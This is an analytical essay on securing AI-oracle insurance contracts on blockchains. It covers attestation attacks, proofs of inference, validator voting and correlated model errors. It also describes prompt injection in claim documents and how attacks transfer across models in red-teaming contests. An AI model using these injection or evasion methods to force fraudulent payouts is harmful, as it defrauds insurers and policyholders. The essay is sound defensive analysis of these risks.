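The attack exploits a shortcut in how server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always looks the same in encrypted form. When an Intel processor signs an attestation, it reads entries from a table, and which entries it reads depends on a secret number. The researchers recorded what each entry looked like when encrypted, watched which ones the processor read, and worked out the secret number from a single signature without decrypting anything.

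They could then sign any attestation with a key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own while running a language model application with no protection. An insurance operator who did this could skip the model, write PAY and attach evidence that the approved model had produced it. A single false $5,000 claim would pay for the equipment five times.

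AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because the product isn't meant to resist physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar reply from Intel and found no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside research. Intel has also indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in its existing processors, according to Chuang and colleagues.

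The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre, where physical attacks are harder (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). But many blockchain services let anyone join from anywhere if their machine presents a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects have responded by checking that a processor is in a secure location, or by accepting only specific processors. These restrictions would exclude an operator who tampers with hardware at home, but the contract would then depend on the cloud company that guards the building.

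Guarding the hardware doesn't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited a second flaw to extract the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

### Recomputing a disputed answer

An optimistic scheme needs no special hardware. The operator deposits a bond and posts the model's answer. Before the money moves, there is a dispute window in which anyone can run the same model on the same prompt and challenge the posted answer if their result differs. Unlike a challenge to Polymarket's oracle, this one is only about whether the model produced the posted answer, not whether that answer is true.

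The contract can't rerun the whole model, but it can find out who is right by running a single step. Allen and colleagues explain that each side commits to a record of the computer's memory after every step. The contract asks both for the state at the halfway point. If the two states match, the disagreement must come later, and if they differ, it must come earlier. The contract keeps halving the range, about 40 times for a calculation with a trillion steps, until it finds one step where the sides agree on the input and disagree on the output. It then runs that step itself and takes the loser's bond.

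This works only if at least one honest person checks the answer, which requires the model's weights and the full prompt. Anyone with the prompt can recompute a downloadable model's answer, but outsiders can't do this for a closed model because they don't have its weights.

The bond also has to be large enough. If somebody checks a share *q* of answers and a false PAY is worth $5,000 to the operator, cheating is unprofitable when the bond exceeds

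$5,000 × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

A bond of just over $5,000 is enough if checkers look at half of all answers, but it has to exceed $45,000 if they look at only one in ten. Checkers who never find a cheat earn nothing from bonds, so they may gradually stop looking.

Arbitrum and Optimism, two services that process transactions for Ethereum, already settle disputes over ordinary programs this way. Allen and colleagues say the method has not suited machine learning because updating the cryptographic record every time the program writes to memory is too slow. A newer system, OPML, first finds the disputed part of the program and translates only that part into basic instructions. Researchers don't yet know which design would add the least overhead to a normal run.

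### Why two honest runs can disagree

A more basic difficulty with recomputation is that an honest operator and an honest checker can get different replies, even if both always take the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such additions, and their order depends on how the software divides the work among parts of a processor.

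*LLM-42* (2026) explains that this order can change with how many other customers' requests the computer handles in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can then produce different text in a batch than it does alone. When the change reverses a near-tie between two tokens, every later token builds on the different choice.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this on four models and five tasks, in 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The outputs varied between set-ups when the models used 16-bit numbers, as they commonly do. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which are rounded much less, but what remains may still be too much when a mismatch costs somebody their bond.

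One solution is to fix the order of the additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that custom software can make the output identical to the last bit. It also reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified batch effects as a main reason models seem inconsistent to users.

Another approach is to use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, a downloadable model with about 32 billion parameters, does this. It took 1.86 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and write a short reply, about 75% longer than ordinary serving software took on the same processor (about 1.06 seconds), although the two programs differ in other ways too.

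The whole-number version is also a slightly different model. Its most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. An insurer who tested the original would need to test the new version too.

TAO, another system that Allen and colleagues describe, accepts small differences instead. It sets a tolerance for each operation, based on known rounding limits and measurements from different processors, and treats any larger difference as possible fraud. Operators can keep using the normal software at its normal speed, but a dishonest one might be able to use the tolerance to change the decision on a claim where PAY and REJECT are nearly tied.

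### Proofs that nobody has to recompute

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check a calculation without repeating it or seeing its secret parts. The method is easiest to see in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation.

Suppose an operator says that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. Each table has 5,000 rows and columns, so repeating the multiplication the usual way takes 125 billion small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a column of 5,000 random numbers, *v*, and test whether

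*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*.

This takes only 75 million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two sides almost certainly differ. When the checker, like Sable, uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, the chance that a wrong *C* passes is at most about one in two billion.

Sable uses sumcheck, a more elaborate test of this kind that doesn't require the checker to have the full tables. The operator first commits to the numbers in the calculation. The software then derives the random challenges from those commitments, so the operator can't tailor the numbers to the test. Other equations cover the rounding, the choice of tokens and where the reply stops.

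Proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388.3 seconds for one proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one processor to prove a run of its 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens, which costs about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes about 50 times as long as running the whole-number model.

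FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, handles a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times relative to running the model.

| Method | Who or what must be trusted | Delay | Cost | Largest model |
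|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | About as long as a normal reply | One run plus some overhead | Whatever fits in the protected hardware |
| Optimistic recomputation | At least one honest checker with the weights and prompt | The whole dispute window | One run by the operator and one by each checker, plus bonds | In principle, any model that checkers can run |
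| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the proof software | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens in Sable | 6.4 cents for that proof | 400.7 billion parameters in FlashProve |

A delay of a minute and a half and a cost of six cents are negligible for a $5,000 insurance claim. Getting the proof to the contract is harder. Sable's proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 18.8 seconds to check on one processor core, and every validator on a conventional blockchain would have to repeat that check. Solberg intends to shrink the proof by proving that the check succeeded, but has built only part of that system. FlashProve's proofs are about 18.8 MB, still far more data than an ordinary transaction carries.

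Contracts can already check proofs for smaller models. Allen and colleagues describe Qiro, a lending project that posts proofs of its credit-risk calculations on the chain. For a language model, a contract could store only a fingerprint of the proof and let an auditor check the proof itself. The contract would then have to either pay before the audit or wait for it, much as in an optimistic scheme.

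The current systems have other limits that matter for insurance. Sable doesn't hide the model's weights. A customer could reconstruct all of them after about 19,000 proofs, so Sable suits only models that are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but it works on 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) at a time, according to Solberg, whose system competes with it. An insurance policy alone can be longer than that.

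By default, a FlashProve proof also covers only one token. This would be enough if the model answered PAY or REJECT immediately. If it reasoned first, the operator could write false reasoning in favour of the claim, let the model add the final PAY, and prove only that last token. An optional setting checks every token of the reply, but less strictly.

Another method can catch a substituted model with much less computation. The operator commits to a record of the whole network's activity, and the checker follows one randomly chosen path through the network. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.44 milliseconds. Allen and colleagues caution that this works against an operator who runs the wrong model, but not yet against one who fabricates the whole record.

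### A valid proof of a wrong answer

Suppose the operator is honest, the proof system has no flaws, and a fraudster's repair report contains an injected instruction to approve the claim. The approved model follows the instruction and outputs PAY. The operator's proof is valid because *W* is the approved model, *x* is the prompt it received, and *y* is its output.

The other methods fail in the same way. The hardware signs the answer because the approved program produced it. A checker who reruns the model also gets PAY, so they would lose a bond by challenging the calculation. The same happens when a claim includes a forged invoice, or when the model always mistakes a slow leak for a burst pipe. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct", and a language model's judgement can be wrong even when its code is correct.

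The proof also doesn't show where the prompt came from. A contract can compare the instructions, the policy and the claimant's account with copies on the chain. Solberg notes that a customer who knows the full prompt will reject a proof that includes a hidden addition. But the chain holds only a link to the repair report. A dishonest operator could download the report, change "slow leak" to "burst pipe", and prove that the model answered PAY when given the edited text. To prevent this, the contract needs separate evidence that the text came from the linked page.

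The proof also needs to cover the code that turns the model's reply into a verdict. Otherwise, an operator could prove that the model wrote a rejection and then use faulty software that reads it as PAY.

Verified inference can help a fraudster who tests claims on a private copy of the model. If the contract uses a public model that gives the same output everywhere and always picks the most probable token, a fraudster who knows the full prompt and finds a claim that works on the private copy can be nearly certain that it will work on the contract. Choosing tokens randomly would make the result less predictable, but it would also make honest claimants' payments depend partly on luck.

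### What the contract gains

The evidence is still useful despite these limits. If the contract requires a sound proof of the whole process, including where the report came from, neither the operator nor someone who steals the signing key can forge a PAY answer, though the operator can still refuse to answer.

Proving which model ran also reveals when a provider replaces a model without changing its name. The new weights won't match the published fingerprint, so the contract can reject the answer until someone approves the change. For this to work, the provider has to publish the fingerprint and supply the evidence, because an oracle operator can't do this alone for a closed model.

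The evidence is also useful after a bad payment. If the operator has kept the full prompt, an investigator can rerun the approved model and confirm that it answered PAY, which clears the operator of changing the verdict. The investigator can then delete a suspicious sentence from the repair report and run the model again. If the answer changes to REJECT, the model approved the claim because of that sentence. The fraudster already has the $5,000 by then, but the insurer knows what to look for in later claims.

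## Are several models voting safer than one?

Proof that the approved model returned PAY doesn't help if that answer is wrong. Checking with other models might help, because a claim that deceives one model may not deceive another. GenLayer has built its blockchain around this idea, although the network doesn't yet appear to have protected real money.

### How GenLayer's validators vote

GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* describes a procedure in which the blockchain picks five validators at random for each decision. It uses a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers along with proof that nobody rigged them. GenLayer says this prevents an attacker from predicting which validators will judge a claim.

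One of the five validators becomes the leader. It reads the claim, runs its model and proposes an answer. The other four repeat the work with their own models and vote on whether their results are equivalent to the leader's. The answer passes if at least three of the five agree. Otherwise, a new leader repeats the process. If the validators still can't agree, GenLayer may mark the transaction as "Undetermined", so the contract needs a rule for that outcome.

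The contract's developer decides what counts as equivalent. In GenLayer's storm insurance example, two answers match if both confirm a hurricane and roughly agree on its category and location. The burst-pipe contract could require the same word, PAY or REJECT. For longer answers, a language model can make the comparison, but this gives an attacker one more prompt to influence. Developers can also save fees by switching off the comparison and trusting the leader, but the contract then depends on a single model again.

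An accepted answer becomes final only after a waiting period, which a founding member of GenLayer put at 30 minutes in an interview with DL News. During that time, anyone can appeal by posting a bond. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators then join and first decide whether the answer should be reconsidered. If so, a new leader proposes an answer, and the old and new validators all vote on it. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators. GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury* gives a maximum of 1,000, which would take about eight doublings starting from five. Appellants receive a reward if they succeed and may lose their bond if they fail.

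An honest claimant has a reason to appeal a wrong REJECT, but a wrong PAY will stand unless somebody who cares about the pool notices it in time. Fraudsters can also appeal, which gives them a second chance to fool a majority for the price of a bond.

GenLayer also lets each validator filter a prompt before passing it to its model, which the company calls greyboxing. It lists three methods. Paraphrasing rewrites the text in different words, and retokenization splits it into different tokens. A perplexity check flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as random characters. Validators can set their filters differently, so a disguised instruction would have to get past several different filters.

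These filters seem to work best against attacks that use random characters. They would probably work less well against a fluent sentence saying that an assessor has already approved the claim, because it looks ordinary and keeps its meaning when reworded. Paraphrasing could also harm an honest claimant if it changed "burst" to "leaked". GenLayer advises developers to keep users' text out of the prompt where possible, but an insurance model has to read the claimant's account.

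### The jury theorem

GenLayer bases its case for voting on the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows.

For five voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

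The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five votes are correct. If each model is right 80% of the time, these are 20.48%, 40.96% and 32.77%, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

The same formula applies to attacks if *p* is the chance that a false claim fools one model. When *p* is 10%, the chance that the claim fools at least three of the five models is only 0.86%. If each attempt costs $20 and a successful one pays $5,000, voting cuts the attacker's average profit from $480 to about $23 per attempt. An extra fee of $25 per attempt would then make the attack unprofitable.

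The theorem also implies that voting makes the decision worse when each model is more likely to be wrong than right. If a claim has a 70% chance of fooling each model, it has an 83.7% chance of fooling the majority, and attackers look for such claims.

### When the models fail together

Independence is a demanding assumption. Suppose that with probability 0.6 all five models respond alike, so a false claim fools either all of them or none, and that otherwise they respond independently. The attack now succeeds with probability

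0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.86% = 6.3%.

Adding validators can shrink only the second term, so the attacker's success rate can't fall below 6%, even with 1,000 validators. Voting cuts that rate by little more than a third, whereas independent models would have cut it by a factor of nearly twelve. Voting also lowers accuracy on honest claims from 94.2% to 85.7%.

The 0.6 figure is only an illustration, but the limit is general. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a standard statistical model of correlated errors, the majority's error rate levels off above zero no matter how many models vote.

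Running the same model five times doesn't remove the risk. *Semantic Consensus*, an online essay, argues that validators with the same model are independent if each uses its own random numbers to pick tokens, as two rolls of one die are independent. The essay treats bias in the model, like bias in the die, as a separate concern.

The argument holds for any single claim, but it doesn't lead to the accuracy that the jury theorem predicts across many claims. If a model always judges 80 claims out of 100 correctly and always misjudges the other 20, five copies will agree every time, and the majority will be right on 80%. For the majority to reach 94.2%, the model would need an 80% chance of being right on every claim. Qwen Max was much closer to the first case, giving the same answer in all three runs on 96% of disputed Polymarket markets.

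### A voting oracle on Kalshi questions

Kota tested voting on the kind of question an oracle has to settle. Three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered 1,189 questions from Kalshi. For each question, the models received the same set of up to ten search results and answered separately.

A simple majority vote was right 82.93% of the time, compared with 82.42% for the best single model. Giving more weight to confident models raised the vote's accuracy to 83.43%, or 12 more correct answers than the best single model. Kota calls this improvement significant but reports no statistical test of it. The questions also came from only 703 markets, so many were closely related.

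Three independent models with similar accuracy would have reached about 91% accuracy by voting. But these models' errors had correlations of 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two models fail on exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

One question was whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The search results implied cuts of about $825 billion, and all three models inferred that the total would probably pass the threshold. They still answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. The correct answer was yes, but no voting method could have produced it because all three models had answered no.

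Voting can also overrule a model that is right. On election questions, the best single model scored 95.0% and the weighted vote 91.3%. On other political questions, the vote scored 79.4%, higher than the best single model's 76.2%.

Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider. Accuracy in this version was only about 76%, but the models were already doing worse before the debate started. When all three agreed from the outset, they were right 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% in the version without debate. Different prompts may be part of the reason. Kota attributes the low accuracy to confident but mistaken models persuading others to abandon correct answers. The data don't support this as the main cause, because only 88 individual answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better.

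When all three models agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.87% of the time. They met both conditions on 563 questions, or 47% of the total, and an insurer could send the rest to a person. Accuracy might be lower on new questions, because Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions. Agreement alone was less reliable, as all three models agreed on the wrong answer to about 114 questions.

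The models were small or fairly old, and stronger ones would probably do better. They also shared one evidence source, which may have made their errors more alike than if each had searched separately. An insurance panel would have the same problem, because every model has to judge the same repair report. Nobody attacked the system, but Kota points out that a planted web page would have reached all three models.

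### Shared errors in other tests

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a more varied panel of nine models from seven families. In two tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, they chose between two explanations. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports tests in which 15 models voted on legal questions. In most of the tests, the best model alone did better than the vote.

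| Study | Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kota | Settling prediction markets | 3 | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli | Choosing an explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Legal questions | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

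The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because researchers identified the best model after seeing the results. An insurer has to choose in advance and may choose badly. On the first set of sentences, Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5%, so the vote's 72.0% was 4.5 percentage points higher than a random pick would have scored on average.

Kohli converts the overlap in errors into a number of effective votes:

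*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models, *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, and *n* is the number of effective votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. At the same correlation, five models would supply about two effective votes, and 1,000 would supply fewer than 2.6. GenLayer's largest possible appeal would therefore add only about 0.6 effective votes to the two supplied by the original five models.

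People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, and models may overlap less on clear-cut claims. Still, a separate task, choosing the better of two replies, also gave about two effective votes.

Even an accurate average correlation between models' errors doesn't determine how often the majority vote is wrong. Suppose three models vote on claims of four equally common types. In Panel A, all three models judge the first type correctly, and a different pair misjudges each of the other three types. In Panel B, all three models misjudge the first type, and a different single model misjudges each of the others. In both panels, every model is wrong half the time and every pair of models has uncorrelated errors, but the majority is wrong on 75% of claims in Panel A and 25% in Panel B.

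*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. All 67 models it tested failed on 17 of 330 competition maths questions, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations implied a rate of only about 2%. Voting can't produce a correct answer that none of the models gives. Newer models would probably solve more of those questions, but they could still share mistakes on others.

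Choosing models from different companies gives limited protection because their errors tend to overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies. When the only choices are PAY and REJECT, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the safety of voting in the insurance contract depends on whether the models fail on the same claims.

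Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this by measuring how often two models accept the same false statement. If both have an error rate of *p* on false statements and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one version of the test. If each model had an error rate of 10%, that reduction would lower shared false acceptances, where both models wrongly accept, from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate to 5% would lower them more, to 2.0%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. In the actual tests, mixing families lowered shared false acceptances slightly with one method and raised them slightly with another.

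Using diverse models helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that panels chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than other equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks tested, though the gains were mostly small. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions.

### Attacks that work on several models

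Models may happen to make the same mistakes, but an attacker can deliberately search for text that fools several of them at once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models.

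Whether an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it was first used against. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to fool, but the 44 tested attacks that had beaten it worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. Attacks on the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. These results may exaggerate how well attacks transfer, because attackers in the contest had more information than usual and could adapt one model's attack for another.

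Suppose an attack fools the strongest of five models and has a 60% chance of fooling each of the other four. Even if those four respond independently, the attack has an 82% chance of fooling a majority. If three of the five validators use weak models, an attack that fools those three is enough, even if it fails against the strongest model.

Random selection hides which validators will judge a claim, but the attacker may only need to know which models are popular. If an attack works on the models that 60% of validators use, it has a 68% chance of fooling a majority of five randomly chosen validators and about a 98% chance with 101. If only 40% of validators are vulnerable, the chance falls from 32% with five validators to about 2% with 101. Appeals to a larger group therefore protect the contract only when most of the network would resist the attack.

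Voting can still make injection harder. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees have made AI judges more resistant to it, although models trained on overlapping data can't be fully independent. GenLayer describes voting as an extra layer of protection, since an attacker has to fool most of the models. But it concedes that this "is not enough", because researchers have found attacks that work on all models. It relies on greyboxing to make such attacks harder.

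### Dishonest validators

A validator can also lie about what its model said. If an attacker runs 10% of validators and each has an equal chance of selection, the attacker gets at least three of the five seats 0.86% of the time. Treating the seats as independent is reasonable here because the draw is random. The attacker gets a single seat much more often, and that can still help an injection attack, because the false claim then has to fool only two of the other four models. If it fools each independently with probability 10%, the attack's chance of success rises from 0.86% with no dishonest validators to 5.2% with one.

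In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether groups of models could agree on a number by exchanging proposals. Even with no malicious participant, the groups reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups using the larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller model. Bigger groups succeeded less often.

Adding even one malicious agent to eight honest ones sharply reduced agreement. The group usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. The rarity of invalid results is only slightly reassuring for a contract, because the researchers had instructed the malicious agents to prevent agreement, while an attacker who wants a PAY answer would try to steer the vote. GenLayer's validators may get stuck less often, because they vote on a proposal without negotiating.

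Having one leader creates further risks. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) explains that a series of malicious leaders can cause long delays, and that a poor proposal can win a majority even when other participants have better answers.

Small details of the counting rules can also change the result. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found a flaw in their own voting system. Eight honest agents had split 5–3 against a claim. Two malicious agents then voted with the minority, and the published tie-break rule settled the 5–5 tie in the claim's favour. They fixed the flaw with four lines of code. GenLayer's odd-sized groups avoid most ties, but a validator that fails to respond could leave an even number of votes.

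### Paying validators to agree

GenLayer plans to reward validators who vote with the majority and penalise those who don't, because it has no separate way to check which answers are correct. If four validators used a popular model that mistakes slow leaks for burst pipes, and a fifth used a better model that correctly rejected the claim, the fifth would lose money.

Validators therefore have a reason to choose the model that everyone else uses. Suppose a validator earns $1 for voting with the majority and loses $5 otherwise. A validator using a popular model that matches the majority 98% of the time earns an average of $0.88 per vote. Switching to an equally accurate but less common model that matches the majority 90% of the time would reduce that average to $0.40.

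GenLayer acknowledges part of this incentive. It expects a validator in a large appeal to choose a powerful model with the "highest likelihood to agree with the majority". GenLayer's *GenVM Configuration* advises validators that better models improve their "consensus accuracy" and so affect their rewards. The incentive usefully pushes validators away from bad models, but it also pushes them away from good models whose answers differ from the majority's.

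GenLayer's *Run a Validator* could further concentrate validators' choices of model. It suggests using a leading model first and names three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with a few cheaper alternatives. Because the list covers several companies, following it wouldn't put every validator on the same model, but an attacker could test an attack on every listed model beforehand.

A validator could also save money by always approving the leader's answer without running a model. GenLayer estimated that this wouldn't be worthwhile if fees were 60 to 100 times the cost of running the models, and planned to test the estimate on Bradbury.

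The company says the GenLayer Foundation could address the diversity problem by rewarding the least-used models and subsidising particular set-ups. Validators would report which model they used for each transaction. Without verified inference, however, a validator could claim the bonus for a rare model while running a popular one. The bonus might also encourage validators to use weak models, and results from Gorbett and colleagues suggest that lower accuracy could cancel out the benefit of diversity. In January 2026, GenLayer was still working out how to measure the effect of correlated models.

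According to eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide, some of Ethereum's penalties grow when many validators fail together, which encourages them to use different software from one another. Ethereum can impose these penalties because its rules define the offences, such as signing two conflicting votes. GenLayer can't as easily penalise validators for being wrong together, because when most of them are wrong, the network records their answer as correct.

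### Which failures a vote can fix

The strongest argument for voting is that it protects against outages. Suppose five validators each use a different provider, and each provider has the 99.46% uptime that Anthropic reported for its API. If outages were independent, at least three providers would be down together for about 12 seconds in 90 days, compared with nearly 12 hours for one provider alone. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping failures in September 2026, so the real figure would be higher than 12 seconds, but it should still be much lower than with a single provider.

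Voting also limits the power of any one provider or operator. If OpenAI changes a model or refuses to process a claim about arson, this affects only the validators using that model. A thief who steals one validator's key gets one vote, whereas a thief with the key in the single-oracle design could approve every open claim. If one model misreads the date on a repair report, the other four can outvote it.

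A forged invoice is different, because every validator reads the same forgery. If each validator downloaded the document separately, that would expose a website that shows different versions to different visitors, but the fraudster can send all five the same false document. Xu and Ounis found that even checking whether agents agree in their reasoning doesn't protect against poisoned evidence.

Voting also doesn't remove weaknesses the models share, and attackers can test claims privately to help find them. Testing 1,000 versions of a false claim costs $50 on one model and only $250 on five similarly priced models. If each version had an independent 10% chance of fooling each model, about nine would fool at least three of the five. If the models tended to fail together, as in the earlier example, about 63 would. The attacker can then submit only the versions that fooled a majority in private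 tests.

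## What limits the loss when the model is wrong or deceived?

An insurer can try to make its model harder to fool, and it can limit how much money a wrong PAY releases in case the model is fooled anyway. Models have become much harder to fool, but recent tests suggest that this isn't enough for a contract whose payments are irreversible.

### How far the model can be hardened

Developers have often tested defences against prompt injection on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker sees what fails and tries something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used people and programs that adapted in this way to fully or substantially break 12 well-known defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small model. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and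 the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8%.

Leading models do better. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker could use its full query budget.

Suppose the insurance model were equally vulnerable. Running 150 private tests at five cents each would cost $7.50 and have a 13% chance of finding a false claim that works. If the attacker submitted only claims that had worked in private, and these also worked on the contract, the average profit would be about $640.

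In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant some secrets and invited people to extract them by email (Willison, 2026). The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison thinks AI companies' training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

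If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. That upper bound is well under the 0.4% an attacker needs to break even when a false claim costs $20, but slightly above the 0.04% needed when it costs $2. The estimate covers only attempts like those people made, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

The assistant also had an easier job than the insurance model because it could safely ignore every instruction in an email, while the insurance model has to let the repair report influence its verdict. Participants in the challenge also could not win by submitting a forged invoice.

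The tests that broke defences also don't settle whether a contract's defences would fail, because they let attackers watch how the defended system responded and revise their text, often many times. Attackers would learn less from a contract that charges for each claim and keeps its prompt secret, unless they had a good private copy of the system.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with over 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked the model's replies before users saw them. Allen and colleagues similarly argue that defences inside the model will prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy, and that the surrounding system has to provide security.

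That code had a big advantage because it had access to the secret and could search each reply for it. The insurance contract can't detect a wrong PAY from the word alone, but it can limit the effect of a PAY.

### Restricting what goes in and out

GenLayer's *Prompt Injection* advises developers to keep users' text out of the prompt where possible, restrict what the model can output, and keep the contract's own logic simple. It suggests adding human review for critical decisions.

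The insurance contract could replace the written account with a form that has fields for a date, a cause chosen from a list and the repair cost. A date field has no room for an injected instruction. The contract could also accept repair reports only from approved plumbers, who would sign them with their own keys. A fraudster could then no longer invent a plumber or edit a signed report.

Some honest claimants would suffer. A person whose pipe burst because of a neighbour's building work might not find that cause on the list, and someone in a remote village might have no approved plumber nearby. The insurer gains power by writing the form and choosing the plumbers, and the plumbers could raise their prices or sell false reports. If every answer comes from a list, ordinary code can decide the claim and the contract doesn't need a model.

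Restricting the model's output limits the loss with little burden on honest claimants. The rebuilt contract accepts only PAY, REJECT or REFER, which sends the claim to a person. The contract itself fixes the amount and pays only the address that bought the policy. An injected instruction therefore can't redirect or increase the payment, as the Bankr attacker's message could. However, a claimant who has lost access to that address can't ask for payment elsewhere.

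Ordinary code can also check part of the model's work. If the model has to return the date of the damage and the invoice number with its verdict, the code can compare the date with the policy and look for the same invoice in earlier claims. The date check would catch a model that wrongly accepts damage from the day before the policy began, provided the model extracts the date correctly. A plumber's typing error could make an honest claim fail the same check, so the code should refer failed claims to a person rather than reject them. These checks don't protect against someone who can update the code, because that person can change who gets paid.

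### Caps and delays

The contract already limits each payment to $5,000. At that limit, an attacker who spends $20 per claim would break even if 0.4% of claims succeeded. Lowering the limit to $1,500 would raise that rate to 1.33%, but an honest policyholder with a $5,000 repair would have to pay the other $3,500.

A daily cap limits the total. Suppose the contract pays at most $25,000, or five claims, in any 24 hours. If the insurer takes *t* days to notice an attack and stop payments, the pool loses at most

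$25,000 × *t*,

with *t* rounded up to a whole number of days. A thief with the oracle's signing key could have emptied the original $500,000 pool at once. With the cap, an insurer that reacts within three days loses no more than $75,000, or 15% of the pool.

The cap has to apply to any 24-hour period, not to each calendar day. Otherwise, the thief could take $25,000 just before midnight and another $25,000 just after it.

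The cap delays payments to honest claimants when many of them need money at once. If a hard frost bursts 40 pipes in one night, the last five claimants have to wait a week, and any approved fraudulent claims would make the queue longer. The cap also does little to stop a patient fraudster, because one false claim a week stays far below it and costs the pool $260,000 a year.

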